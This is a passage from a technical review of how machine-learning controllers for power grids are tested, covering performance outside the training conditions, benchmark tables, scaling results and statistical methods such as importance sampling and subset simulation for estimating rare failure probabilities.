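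The optimality gap also measures only cost, and the network's proposals could still break limits. Finding the 100 most expensive cases required solving the outage cases first, so in this experiment the method reduced the amount of training data but not the work of generating it. Arowolo and Cremer suggest that existing security analysis tools or fast approximations could identify the expensive cases instead.

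### Why the test score is no longer a failure rate

Data concentrated near the boundary are not representative of operation. Suppose 80% of a developer's test points are near the boundary, but the grid operates there in only 3% of hours. The model errs on 10% of the points near the boundary and 0.1% of the others. Its error rate is then about 8% in the test (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.1%) but about 0.4% in operation (0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 0.1%).

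Reweighting can correct this, as in the earlier example of demand and wind, using the importance weights explained in the later discussion of rare failures. Each boundary point would have a weight of 0.03/0.8 and each ordinary (non-boundary) point a weight of 0.97/0.2, so one ordinary point would count as much as about 129 boundary points. If the test has 1,000 points, only 200 are ordinary, and there is an 82% chance that the model makes no errors on them. The estimate would then miss about a quarter of the true error rate.

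Directed walks also make it hard to weight individual points correctly. The developer must know how likely the method was to produce each point, which depends on the starting point, the steps and the neighbours collected along the way. Weighting whole groups avoids that calculation, but it is accurate only if the sampled points in each group resemble those the controller meets in operation.

A separate test set is simpler. In *Data-Driven Decision Making for Enhancing Small-Signal Stability in Hybrid AC/DC Grids*, Rossi, Costa Dilmé and colleagues (2025) steered their training samples towards the stability margin but drew validation samples separately from the whole operating space. To estimate a failure rate, a developer would instead draw the test set from operating records or a realistic forecast. A second test set near the limit of safe operation would still be useful for finding faults.

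Balanced training data can also cause false alarms. If a model misclassifies 5% of secure points as insecure, and the grid is insecure in 10 of 10,000 hours, the model will raise about 500 false alarms, and operators may start to ignore it. This problem would show up in an operational test set but not in one with equal numbers of secure and insecure points.

### The simulated boundary may be in the wrong place

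Neither reweighting nor a separate simulated test set helps if the simulator is wrong. Giraud and colleagues set loads to 80% of nominal, included no renewable generation and used the same simplified model for every generator. Thams and colleagues left out a few line outages because no generator settings let the public grid models withstand them, and they note that this would not happen on a real grid.

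Concentrated sampling is especially vulnerable to such errors because the band is narrow. If the simulator overstates the damping ratio by half a percentage point, the true 3% boundary lies where the simulator shows 3.5%, outside the band that holds most of the samples. A model could learn the simulated boundary almost perfectly and still classify insecure points as secure. Rossi and colleagues check each decision with an exact stability calculation before using it, which catches the learned model's mistakes but not errors in the grid data behind the calculation.

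A developer needs measurements from the real grid to check whether the boundary is in the right place. Utilities can record the oscillations that follow ordinary events, such as switching a line, and estimate the damping ratio from how quickly they fade. The developer can simulate the same operating points and compare the results. Few of these measurements will come from near the boundary, so the developer should also vary uncertain parameters in the simulator, such as the settings of generators' control systems, and see how far the boundary moves. If it moves by half a percentage point of damping, the sampling band should be at least that wide on each side, and the required margin should increase too.

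## How do grid models perform outside the conditions they were trained on?

A controller will eventually face conditions that its training data left out, however the developer chooses the samples. Researchers can measure how a model performs in such cases by training it on one set of conditions and testing it on another. In ML-OPF-Bench (October 2026), Liu and colleagues do this for models that propose generator settings.

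The comparison covers 12 methods on the full alternating-current (AC) model of a grid and 11 on the direct-current (DC) model, a linear approximation that leaves out reactive power and fixes every voltage magnitude at its nominal value. Some methods, including an ordinary neural network and a linear formula, are trained only to reproduce the solver's answers. "Physics-informed" methods add a training penalty for broken limits or other physical errors. Hybrid methods pass the model's answer to a conventional calculation that corrects it.

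In the training data, each load varies around its nominal value with a standard deviation of 12%. The researchers then test the 118-bus models in two new conditions without retraining them. One raises the standard deviation to 25%. The other uses a heavily loaded, congested version of the grid, which also has different operating limits. These are the average errors in generator output for some of the AC methods:

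| Method | Typical loads | More varied loads | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.306% | 1.549% | 87.063% |
| Linear formula | 0.518% | 1.917% | 100.550% |
| Network with penalties for broken limits | 1.088% | 1.919% | 69.080% |
| The same network, then a solver | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% |

The ordinary network ranked first among the AC methods under typical loads. The error is a percentage of average output, so a model that set every generator to zero would score 100%. The network's error of 87% was only slightly better. On average, its proposals pushed the balancing generator about 1,725 MW outside its limits and loaded the worst line to more than twice its rating.

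The heavy-load test is somewhat unfair because the limits change but the network receives only the loads as input. Even a perfect imitator of the original solver would have failed. The test with more varied loads avoids this problem but is mild. If the loads vary independently, the total of 99 equal loads has a standard deviation of about 1.2% in training and 2.5% in this test, so neither includes very high total demand. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how far demand can rise before the network fails. Tests at 105%, 110% and 120% of nominal demand, with the limits unchanged, would show this.

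### When a conventional calculation does the work

The method in the last row of the table runs a power flow on the network's proposed settings and checks the limits. If the settings break any limit, a conventional solver computes new ones. This happened in every test case under typical loads, so the zero error there reflects the solver's accuracy, not the network's.

The method was also slower than the benchmark's reference solver on the 118-bus grid, taking 564 milliseconds per case compared with 433. On the 300-bus grid it was about nine times faster than the solver, but the recovery step failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

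For the DC model, another hybrid method finds the settings closest to the network's proposal that satisfy all the limits. Under heavy load, its settings broke no limits and cost 3.8% more than the optimum. It took 7 milliseconds per case, while the reference solver took 420 milliseconds under typical conditions. This hybrid seems more promising, although settings that satisfy the DC model can still break voltage limits on a real grid.

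Only these two methods kept violations low under heavy load, and both received the new limits. They would not protect a grid whose operator had the wrong limits on file. Under heavy load, the physics-informed networks had violations about as large as the ordinary network's, because their training penalties were based on the limits of the training grid.

### How a good average hides a broken limit

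On the 300-bus grid with the DC model, the linear formula's proposals broke generator or line limits, with a combined violation score of 0.490, even though they cost only 0.003% less than the solver's on average.

A model can match the solver's total cost while assigning output to the wrong power stations. Suppose two stations have the same cost per megawatt-hour, and the solver assigns 100 MW to each. A model that proposes 150 MW and 50 MW has a cost gap of zero. But if the line from the first station can carry only 120 MW, the proposal overloads it by 25%. Breaking a limit can also make power cheaper, so when cost gaps are averaged, proposals that are too cheap can cancel out proposals that are too expensive. Under heavy load, the ordinary AC network's proposals were 25.5% cheaper than the solver's because they broke limits that the solver enforces.

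A weakness of the violation score is that it adds different quantities together. An increase of 0.1 can mean that a generator is 10 MW outside its limits or that a line is 10% overloaded. An operator would want to see generator and line violations separately, along with the worst case.

A model can also score well because the test is easy. On the 30-bus grid with the DC model, the linear formula matched the solver's output with an error of 0.000%, so a good score there shows only that a neural network can do about as well as the linear formula.

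### Outages missing from the training data

Other experiments remove components from the same grid. Rivera and colleagues used their PF∆ data to test neural networks that calculate power flow instead of choosing generator settings. They measured the mismatch at each bus, which is the difference between the power entering and leaving it. The mismatch should be zero, and a conventional solver reduces it to a few millionths.

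This table gives the average mismatch on the 118-bus grid for CANOS-PF, the paper's most accurate network on ordinary cases. A value of 0.70 is about 70 MVA per bus.

| Training data | Samples | Test: intact grid | Test: one component out | Test: two out | Test: near voltage collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact grid only | 54,000 | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Up to one out | 54,000 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.75 |
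| Up to two out | 54,000 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.72 |
| Up to two out | 18,000 | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Up to two out, half of the cases at or approaching collapse | 54,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The first three rows use the same number of samples, so the differences come from what the samples contain. Adding single outages to the training data reduced the mismatch on double outages by 86%, even though that data included no double outages. Adding double outages as well reduced the mismatch only slightly more.

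Variety also mattered more than quantity. Training on a third of the data roughly doubled the mismatch, while leaving out all outages made the mismatch on single outages 12 times as large. But the effect of variety depends heavily on the model. For PowerFlowNet, another network in the study, adding single outages to the training data reduced the mismatch on them only from 0.52 to 0.40.

Adding cases near collapse to the training data reduced the mismatch in that condition from 0.72 to 0.43 but roughly tripled it on the intact grid.

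In *Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks for Power Flow*, Leyli-abadi, Marot and Picault (2025) found a much larger drop in performance on double outages. They trained networks on 100,000 cases with at most one line out, then tested them with one and with two lines out. They used the DC model and two small grids, with 14 and 36 substations. On the smaller grid, an ordinary network's average error in voltage angle rose 40-fold, from 0.01 with one line out to 0.4 with two. On the larger grid it only doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2, but the network was already poor with one line out. Its average power imbalance at the substations was about 50% in both tests.

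Adding a physics penalty during training reduced the imbalance by only a few percentage points and made the angles less accurate. A hybrid method, which used a network to make a first guess and then improved it with repeated physics calculations, did much better. On the smaller grid, its imbalance was 1% with one line out and 13% with two. The same kind of calculation without a network reached 0% imbalance in both tests, but it needed more steps and was no faster than the conventional solver.

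Double outages reduced this ordinary network's accuracy much more than CANOS-PF's, possibly because the two networks represent a grid differently. CANOS-PF passes information along the lines, so a missing line carries none. An ordinary network receives the line statuses as a list of numbers and has to learn the effect of each combination. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differ in their physics, grids and measures of error.

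### Moving a model to a different grid

Generating training data for a large grid takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to train models on small grids and use them on large ones, but the models fail badly at this. When Rivera and colleagues applied CANOS-PF, trained on the 118-bus grid, to a 500-bus grid, its average mismatch rose from 0.04 to 23 with all components in service. A mismatch of 23 is about 2,300 MVA per bus, more than most power stations produce.

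Sanghi and colleagues tried to improve this transfer for CANOS-PF, PowerFlowNet and a simpler network called GraphConv, using the same 500-bus grid as the target. They tested four changes:

- **Training on the mismatch itself.** Instead of imitating a solver's answers, the network learns to make the power balance at each bus. This clearly helped PowerFlowNet and GraphConv. It didn't help CANOS-PF, whose usual training already penalises the mismatch.
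- **Training on several grids.** Networks trained on the 30-, 57- and 118-bus grids together did about as well as networks trained on the 118-bus grid alone. They remained worse than networks trained on the 500-bus grid.
- **Varying the lines.** The researchers multiplied each line's electrical properties by a random factor, with a standard deviation of 10% for CANOS-PF. This reduced CANOS-PF's average mismatch on the new grid by 54.6% when it trained on the 118-bus grid and by 41.6% when it trained on all three.
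- **Removing more components.** The data already had up to two outages per case, and the researchers removed two more lines or generators at random. This helped GraphConv but could make the other two networks worse.

More variety in the training data therefore helps only in some respects. PF∆ gives each line fixed electrical properties, so every training case for the 118-bus grid has the same 186 sets of values. Varying these values added something the data lacked, though GraphConv, which does not use line properties, did not benefit significantly. The data already included outages, and nobody checked whether the grids with extra outages could work or were still connected.

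Before generating more data, a developer can check which properties of the new conditions never vary in the current data and whether the model receives those properties as inputs. Adding variety is most likely to help when the model does receive them.

A 54.6% cut can also leave a large error. If CANOS-PF started from a mismatch of about 23, as in the earlier experiment, it would still have one of about 10. The mismatch at the worst bus can also be far above the average. In one case the average was 17 and the worst was 775. The best version of CANOS-PF almost matched the worst-case result of the same network trained on the 500-bus grid, but the researchers had not tuned the networks for that grid, so the comparison may make the transferred model look better than it is.

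### Would more data be enough?

More data from the same source improve a model's accuracy fairly predictably. In *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow*, Liu, He and Chen (2026) trained networks for the 118-bus grid on 100 to 40,000 samples. With the AC model, the error in generator output followed 1.2 × D^(−0.389) percent, where D is the number of samples in thousands. Halving the error therefore requires about six times as much data (2^(1/0.389)).

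The same calculation for broken limits gives very different answers. The violations below are the worst in each case, averaged over the test cases, and the last column comes from the researchers' fitted exponents:

| Quantity | 100 samples | 40,000 samples | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in generator output | 2.94% | 0.27% | 6 times as much |
| Line overload | 4.21% | 0.26% | 7 times as much |
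| Active power outside limits | 3.01 MW | 0.39 MW | 28 times as much |
| Reactive power outside limits | 31.4 MVAr | 25.7 MVAr | 10 billion times as much |

Nobody should take the last figure literally, but it means that collecting more samples of the same kind would hardly reduce reactive power violations.

One reason is that the training objective doesn't account for limits. If the cheapest solution runs a generator at its maximum of 200 MW, the objective penalizes proposals of 199 and 201 MW equally, although only the second breaks a limit. Reactive power is also a problem because the network doesn't predict it directly, and it depends strongly on small voltage differences between neighbouring buses. On a line with a reactance of 0.02 per unit, a voltage error of 0.1% at one end changes the reactive power flow by about 5 MVAr.

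ML-OPF-Bench, which comes partly from the same researchers, reports similar results. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 35,000 samples, the ordinary AC network's error fell by 83%, from 1.286% to 0.216%, but its reactive power violation fell by only 43%. With the DC model, the error in generator output fell from 1.79% to 0.32%, while the amount by which generators exceeded their limits rose from 0.1 MW to 1.3 MW. An excess of 1.3 MW is still small, but a developer who tracked only the error would have missed the increase.

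Penalizing a network for breaking limits can help within the training conditions. In the scaling study, these penalties reduced the reactive power violation from 25.7 to 9.1 MVAr with 40,000 samples, but the error in generator output was four times as large. Making the network larger does not reliably help. In ML-OPF-Bench, a four-layer AC network with 512 units per layer had an error of 0.310%, while one with 128 units per layer had an error of 0.206% and used about a fifth of the computation.

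All of these scaling results come from test cases that resemble the training data, so they give no reason to expect that 40,000 samples of ordinary demand would prepare a network for heavy load. The PF∆ results suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should first use it to add samples from conditions missing from the data.

### Controllers that act repeatedly

The models above produce one answer for one state of the grid. ML-OPF-Bench includes a model trained by trial and error, but it too chooses settings once per case, and those settings never affect its later inputs.

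Other learned controllers act repeatedly, and each action affects the grid states they meet next. Their error on separate cases therefore does not directly predict how well they perform over a sequence of actions. Researchers train such agents in Grid2Op, a grid simulator in which an agent can, for example, switch lines or change how they connect at a substation as demand changes. The L2RPN ("Learning to Run a Power Network") competitions and the RL2Grid benchmark both use this simulator.

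Suppose an agent acts every five minutes and has a 0.1% chance at each step of making a mistake that blacks out the grid. A week has 2,016 steps, so if the mistakes are independent, the agent has a 13% chance of avoiding a blackout all week. An error rate that looks excellent on single cases could therefore be disastrous when the agent acts repeatedly. But an agent that sees the effect of a poor action may be able to correct it before it does any harm, which is impossible in a test on single cases. To find out how an agent copes with unfamiliar demand or outages, a developer has to run whole sequences that contain them.

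### From research grids to real ones

These experiments use research grids and simulated cases, and none measures a controller in service at a utility. The 87% error therefore does not estimate how often a deployed system would fail. A utility would probably retrain its model after a major change to the grid, and it could run a power flow on every proposal before applying it.

Real grids may also be harder because they can be much larger. With the same 10,000 training samples, the ordinary AC network's error was 0.306% on the 118-bus grid and 3.995% on the 300-bus grid. A public model of the French transmission grid has 6,470 buses.

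A utility could collect better evidence by running a model for a year without letting it control anything. Engineers would compare its proposals with an exact calculation and report the errors separately for hours that resemble the training data and hours that don't. The trial would use real demand, outages and operating limits. Its main weakness is that a dangerous condition that occurs once in ten years would probably not appear during the trial.

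## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated?

A simulator can test a controller for far more hours than a trial at a utility can, but a good controller may still fail too rarely for random testing to measure. Suppose each run simulates one hour, with demand, weather and outages drawn at random from the distribution expected in operation. If the controller fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n such runs is therefore about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

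To pass this test reliably, a controller must fail much less often than once in a million runs. Even a controller that fails once in ten million runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs.

Estimating the probability takes more runs than bounding it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of runs as (1 − μ)/(με²), where μ is the failure probability and ε is the relative error (the standard error divided by μ). For μ = 10^-6 and ε = 10%, that is about 10^8 runs, enough to see roughly 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a robot that fails in 0.036% of runs and estimates that it would take about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures.

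The table gives the computing time on one processor. Computing one network output and one power flow on the 118-bus grid takes 11 milliseconds per run, while simulating how the grid changes from moment to moment might take a minute.

| Aim | Runs | Time at 11 ms per run | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that μ is below 10^-6 | 3 million | 9 hours | 6 years |
| Estimate μ = 10^-6 with 10% error | 100 million | 13 days | 190 years |
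| Estimate μ = 10^-9 with 10% error | 100 billion | 35 years | 190,000 years |

### When the samples also shape the controller

The 3/n bound applies to a controller that was finished before the test. If a developer uses the same samples to choose the controller's settings, a clean record is weaker evidence, because the settings were picked to suit those samples. Campi and co-authors developed the scenario approach for this situation. The developer draws N random scenarios and finds the cheapest settings that respect the limits in all of them. With d adjustable settings, it is enough to draw

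N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

scenarios. With confidence 1 − β, the chosen settings will then break a limit in a new scenario with probability at most ε. For ten settings, ε = 1% and β = 5%, that is about 2,600 scenarios. Reducing β to one in ten million only doubles the number, to about 5,200. *Scenario optimization for optimal training of Echo State Networks* (2019) notes that the guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as the scenarios are independent and new ones come from the same distribution.

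The guarantee requires a convex problem, in which any mixture of two acceptable choices of settings is also acceptable. In such a problem, at most d scenarios determine the solution. Deleting all the other scenarios would not change it, so those scenarios work much like a separate test set.

Network weights don't have this property. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. But averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes the two neurons identical, which usually makes the network worse. Even if the formula applied, a network with a million weights would need 200 million scenarios for ε = 1%.

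Some methods can use part of the theory. An echo state network keeps most of its weights fixed and trains only the output layer, which can make the training problem convex. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking networks, leaves a trained network unchanged and uses the samples to choose a single number, so d = 1. For example, if the worst line overload in 3,000 random cases is 4%, a developer can use the 3/n bound to be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of operating points produce a larger one.

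Newer theory covers some non-convex problems. In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), the bound depends on the size of the smallest group of scenarios that gives the same solution as the full set. Finding such a group may require removing scenarios one at a time and solving the problem again each time, which for a neural network would mean retraining it repeatedly.

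### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving each failure a smaller weight. Let p(x) be the probability density of conditions x in operation. The developer chooses another distribution q(x), called the proposal, and draws N conditions from it. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) × the sum of w(x) over all runs that fail, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

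If the proposal distribution produces a condition 1,000 times as often as it occurs in operation, each failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal distribution can produce every condition in which the controller might fail.

The ideal proposal is q*(x) = p(x)/μ for conditions that cause a failure and zero for all others. Every run then fails and has a weight of exactly μ, so a single run gives μ with zero variance. Nobody can use this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown μ, but a practical proposal should come as close as possible to sampling only failures, in proportion to p(x).

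Suppose x is a forecast error, measured in standard deviations, that follows a normal distribution, and the controller fails when x exceeds 4.75. The failure probability is then 1.02 × 10^-6. A good proposal is a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4.75, so that half of all runs fail. A failure right at the limit has a weight of 1.3 × 10^-5, and failures further out have smaller weights. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs with this proposal, compared with almost 100 million with plain sampling.

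Controllers that act repeatedly are harder to test this way because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If a proposal makes the disturbance at each of 200 steps 10% less likely than in operation, the weight of the run is (1/0.9)^200, or about 1.4 billion.

### Learning where to sample

Developers rarely know in advance where the failures are. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by starting near the operating distribution and moving towards failure in rounds. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing, such as the highest line loading. Each round has three steps:

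1. Draw conditions from the current proposal, simulate them and compute their scores.
2. Select the worst 10%, say, and treat the mildest score among them as a temporary failure limit. If this goes beyond the real limit, use the real limit.
3. Choose the proposal that maximises the sum of w(x) × log q(x) over the selected runs.

If the proposal is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, step 3 moves its centre to the weighted average of the selected conditions. In the forecast example, apart from sampling noise, the temporary limit would rise from 1.28 to 3.04, 4.60 and 4.75, and the centre would move from 0 to 1.76, 3.32, 4.80 and 4.95. With 1,000 runs in each of these four rounds and another 1,000 for the final estimate, the relative error is about 7%.

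*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers usually select 1% to 20% of runs in each round. The survey lists applications to aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, expresses the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities and doesn't need a formula for the proposal distribution. Each factor is the probability that a run reaches one level of danger given that it has reached the previous one. A probability of 10^-6, for example, is the product of six factors of 0.1. For a standard normal variable, the six corresponding levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.

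The developer simulates 1,000 random conditions, keeps the 100 closest to failure, and copies these to restore the number to 1,000. The developer then makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ. The method accepts a change only if the new condition is still beyond the current level, and it favours changes towards more likely conditions, so the samples follow the operating distribution within that level. The first level takes 1,000 runs and each of the other five takes at least 900, or about 5,500 in total.

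If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be √(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 23%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 30,000 runs. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same condition resemble each other.

Splitting and the cross-entropy method both depend on a score that rises before a failure. Line loading may work well as that score for overloads that build up gradually. But if a controller switches off the wrong line as soon as demand passes a certain value, every run below that value could look equally safe, and the score would not guide the search toward the failure.

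A cascade of outages seems well suited to splitting because it happens in stages. Suppose that 5% of initial outages trip a second line, 10% of those cascades grow to five lines, and 10% of those end in a blackout. The probability of a blackout is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. The developer saves the states with two and five lines out and restarts many runs from each, instead of starting every run from an intact grid.

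The restarted runs must include new random variation, such as in how long a protection device takes to act, or they will all repeat the original. The choice of score also matters, because a score that counted only lost lines would probably have given little warning of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which spread through rising voltage and plant disconnections.

### Searching for the most likely failure

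Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures instead of estimating how often they occur. In this method, which Lee and colleagues developed, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a car's sensors. The program may learn by trial and error, with a reward for bringing the system closer to failure and for choosing likely disturbances. It tries to find the failure-causing sequence of disturbances with the highest probability density.

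Suppose a controller fails if five independent, normally distributed disturbances add up to at least five standard deviations. A single disturbance of five standard deviations would be enough with the other four at zero, but five disturbances of one standard deviation each have a probability density about 22,000 times as high. A search for the most likely failure would therefore find a run of small disturbances, which engineers might overlook, rather than one large shock.

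With the limit at ten, the most likely failure is five disturbances of two each. Raising the limit from five to ten lowers the density of the most likely failure by a factor of about 1,800, but it lowers the failure probability by a factor of about 3,300. The density of the most likely failure is therefore only a rough guide to the failure probability, which also depends on how many other failures there are. Adaptive stress testing can also concentrate on one kind of failure, as it did in an example by Corso and colleagues, where it focused on a single way for a balanced pendulum to fall.

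### Learning from a controller's earlier failures

A learned controller usually fails more often early in its training. According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues use these early failures to train a second network that predicts the probability of failure, P(x), from the starting conditions, x. Their best distribution for choosing which starting conditions to test is proportional to √P(x) × p(x), where p(x) is the probability that x occurs. If two starting conditions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, that one gets ten times as many runs.

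Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested this kind of predictor on a neural network that brakes a simulated car. The car's speed varied, as did the position, size and friction of a patch on the road. The researchers trained the controller for 15,000 runs, then searched for ten failures with each of three methods:

| Search method | Average runs per failure |
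|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30,298 |
| Failure predictor | 24 |
| Model that generates conditions similar to past failures | 6 |

At the failure rate estimated by random sampling, a random test as long as the training would have about a 60% chance of finding no failures. But a developer would still need the importance weights to estimate the controller's failure rate, because finding a failure every six runs doesn't mean that the controller fails in a sixth of runs.

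Vardhan and Sztipanovits also found that the predictor's quality varied greatly between training runs, because a controller that learns by trial and error does not improve steadily. A finished controller may fail in ways that its earlier versions did not, and a predictor trained on the earlier failures could steer the search away from the new ones.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, compared several methods on four simulated systems. In their own method, a neural network sets the distribution of the next disturbance based on the current state. The disturbances can therefore push a pendulum in the direction it is already leaning.

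Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the researchers repeated each trial ten times. The table gives the average relative error and its spread across trials. A negative error means that the method underestimated the failure probability.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10^-5 | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
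| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10^-5 | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10^-5 | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10^-5 | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

The new method was clearly the most accurate. Its average errors are too small to interpret individually, because the reference values, estimated from ten million plain runs, are also uncertain. For the pendulum, ten million runs contain about 196 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of 7%.

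The experiment is weaker evidence about neural-network controllers. The proposal distribution is learned, but the controllers include a rule-based one for the pendulum and a standard car-following formula for the car. The failures are also fairly common compared with those that safety claims usually address.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study much rarer events that arise from a learned model's own random choices. They change the model's weights to make an event more common, then use the altered model as the proposal distribution. They test the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^-9, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

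The cross-entropy method's error on the pendulum is the most worrying result in the table. The estimate was wrong by about half in every trial, with very little spread, because the method's proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction and missed the falls on the other side. A developer who repeated the test ten times would have seen similar answers and might well have trusted them.

### How an estimate can miss half the failures

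The forecast example shows why this mistake is hard to detect. Suppose the controller now fails when the forecast error is above +4.75 or below −4.75. The failure probability doubles to 2.03 × 10^-6, but the developer knows only about the upper limit and leaves the proposal centred on +4.75.

With 10,000 runs, the estimate will be about 1.02 × 10^-6, half the true value. The standard error calculated from the runs is only 2.3% of the estimate, so the 95% interval, about 0.97 to 1.06 × 10^-6, lies well below the true value.

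No failure below −4.75 appears because the proposal produces such a value with a probability of about 10^-21. At a billion runs per second, the first would take around 30,000 years. Its weight would be at least 5 × 10^14, so one among 10,000 runs would raise the estimated probability to at least 50 billion. The method is still unbiased because these rare, extremely large values balance the usual underestimate. The true standard error is about 560, while the developer's calculation gives 0.00000002.

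Missing a failure mode can make the estimate too low by much more than a factor of two. If the lower limit were −3.8, the missed failures would be far more common than the ones the developer found, and the estimate would be about 1/72 of the true value. Arief, Bai and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). They also found the problem in a two-dimensional experiment, where a simple version of the cross-entropy method underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, even though its estimated error was often below 5%. Splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%.

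A developer who knows about both limits can correct the estimate by drawing half the runs around +4.75 and half around −4.75, which gives the right answer with the same relative error of 2.3%. In practice, the developer may not know how many failure modes there are.

A common precaution is to draw a share a of the runs from the operating distribution itself, so that no weight can exceed 1/a. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to calculate a high-confidence bound on the failure probability.

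With a = 10%, a missed failure can no longer produce an estimate of 50 billion, because its weight is at most 10. But only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs can now realistically find one, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.1%, so the estimate will still almost always be half the true value. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that a finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate with a limited number of runs. They treat finding the failure regions as a separate task from fitting the proposal to them.

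If the rest of the proposal never reaches a failure mode, those 1,000 ordinary runs can only bound its probability at 3/1,000. Bounding the probability of unknown failure modes at one in a million would take three million ordinary runs, just as in plain sampling. Importance sampling saves runs by using knowledge of where the failures are, so it can't save as many where that knowledge is missing.

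Another option, used in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), is to keep the operating distribution and correct a classifier's predictions. A fast classifier first estimates how often failures occur across a huge number of conditions. That estimate is then corrected by the average difference between the classifier's predictions and the simulated outcomes in a smaller number of full simulations. The result is unbiased even if the classifier is poor. But if the classifier misses half of the failures in the forecast example, 10,000 simulations will probably contain none of the missed ones, and the estimate will again be too low.

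Developers can at least check the proposal distribution against failures known from other sources, such as past incidents, adaptive stress testing or fuzzing of trained agents. They calculate the weight p(x)/q(x) of each known failure and compare it with the weights in the sample. In the example, all failures in the sample have weights below 1.3 × 10^-5, so a known failure with a weight of 5 × 10^14 would reveal the gap. The Good-Turing estimate would not reveal it, because that estimate requires runs from the operating distribution.

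### A bound that errs on the safe side

Arief and colleagues respond to this danger by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. Their method treats every condition as a failure unless the samples show that it is safe.

This works only if failures are "orthogonally monotone", meaning that making any input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. Suppose the inputs are the amounts by which electricity demand in two cities exceeds normal. If the grid is safe at 30 MW in the first city and 20 MW in the second, it must also be safe at every combination that exceeds neither amount. Each safe sample therefore shows that a whole rectangle of inputs is safe, and every failure must lie outside these rectangles.

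That region is slow to sample because its edge is jagged. The method trains a neural network to learn a simpler boundary, then shifts the boundary until everything on its safe side lies inside the cleared rectangles. An optimiser finds the most likely point in the remaining region, sets aside the part of the region that this point accounts for, and repeats the search until nothing is left. The proposal distribution is a mixture with one component for each of these points, so it covers the whole region.

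In the forecast example, suppose the most extreme safe samples are +4.6 and −4.5. The method would estimate the probability of falling outside this range, which is 5.5 × 10^-6, or 2.7 times the true failure probability. If the developer had never tested anything below −1, the bound would be about 16%. A bound this high is useless as a safety claim, but it makes the missing tests obvious, which ordinary importance sampling would not do.

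In the two-dimensional experiment, the bounds contained the true value at every level tested, even for probabilities around 10^-24. In a random-walk experiment, the upper bound was at most 2.5 times the true value. Arief and colleagues also tested a car following another car, with 15 random inputs. Plain sampling produced no crashes, so it gave no reference value for checking the bound.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

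- **Failures are monotone.** For the car, the researchers supported this with plots of pairs of inputs, using five of the 15 inputs, which is not a proof.
- **The developer knows the input distribution.** The method also needs certain mathematical properties of that distribution, which are hard to calculate for many realistic ones.
- **Extreme inputs are sufficiently rare.** The theory covers "light-tailed" distributions such as the normal, whose probabilities fall at least exponentially.

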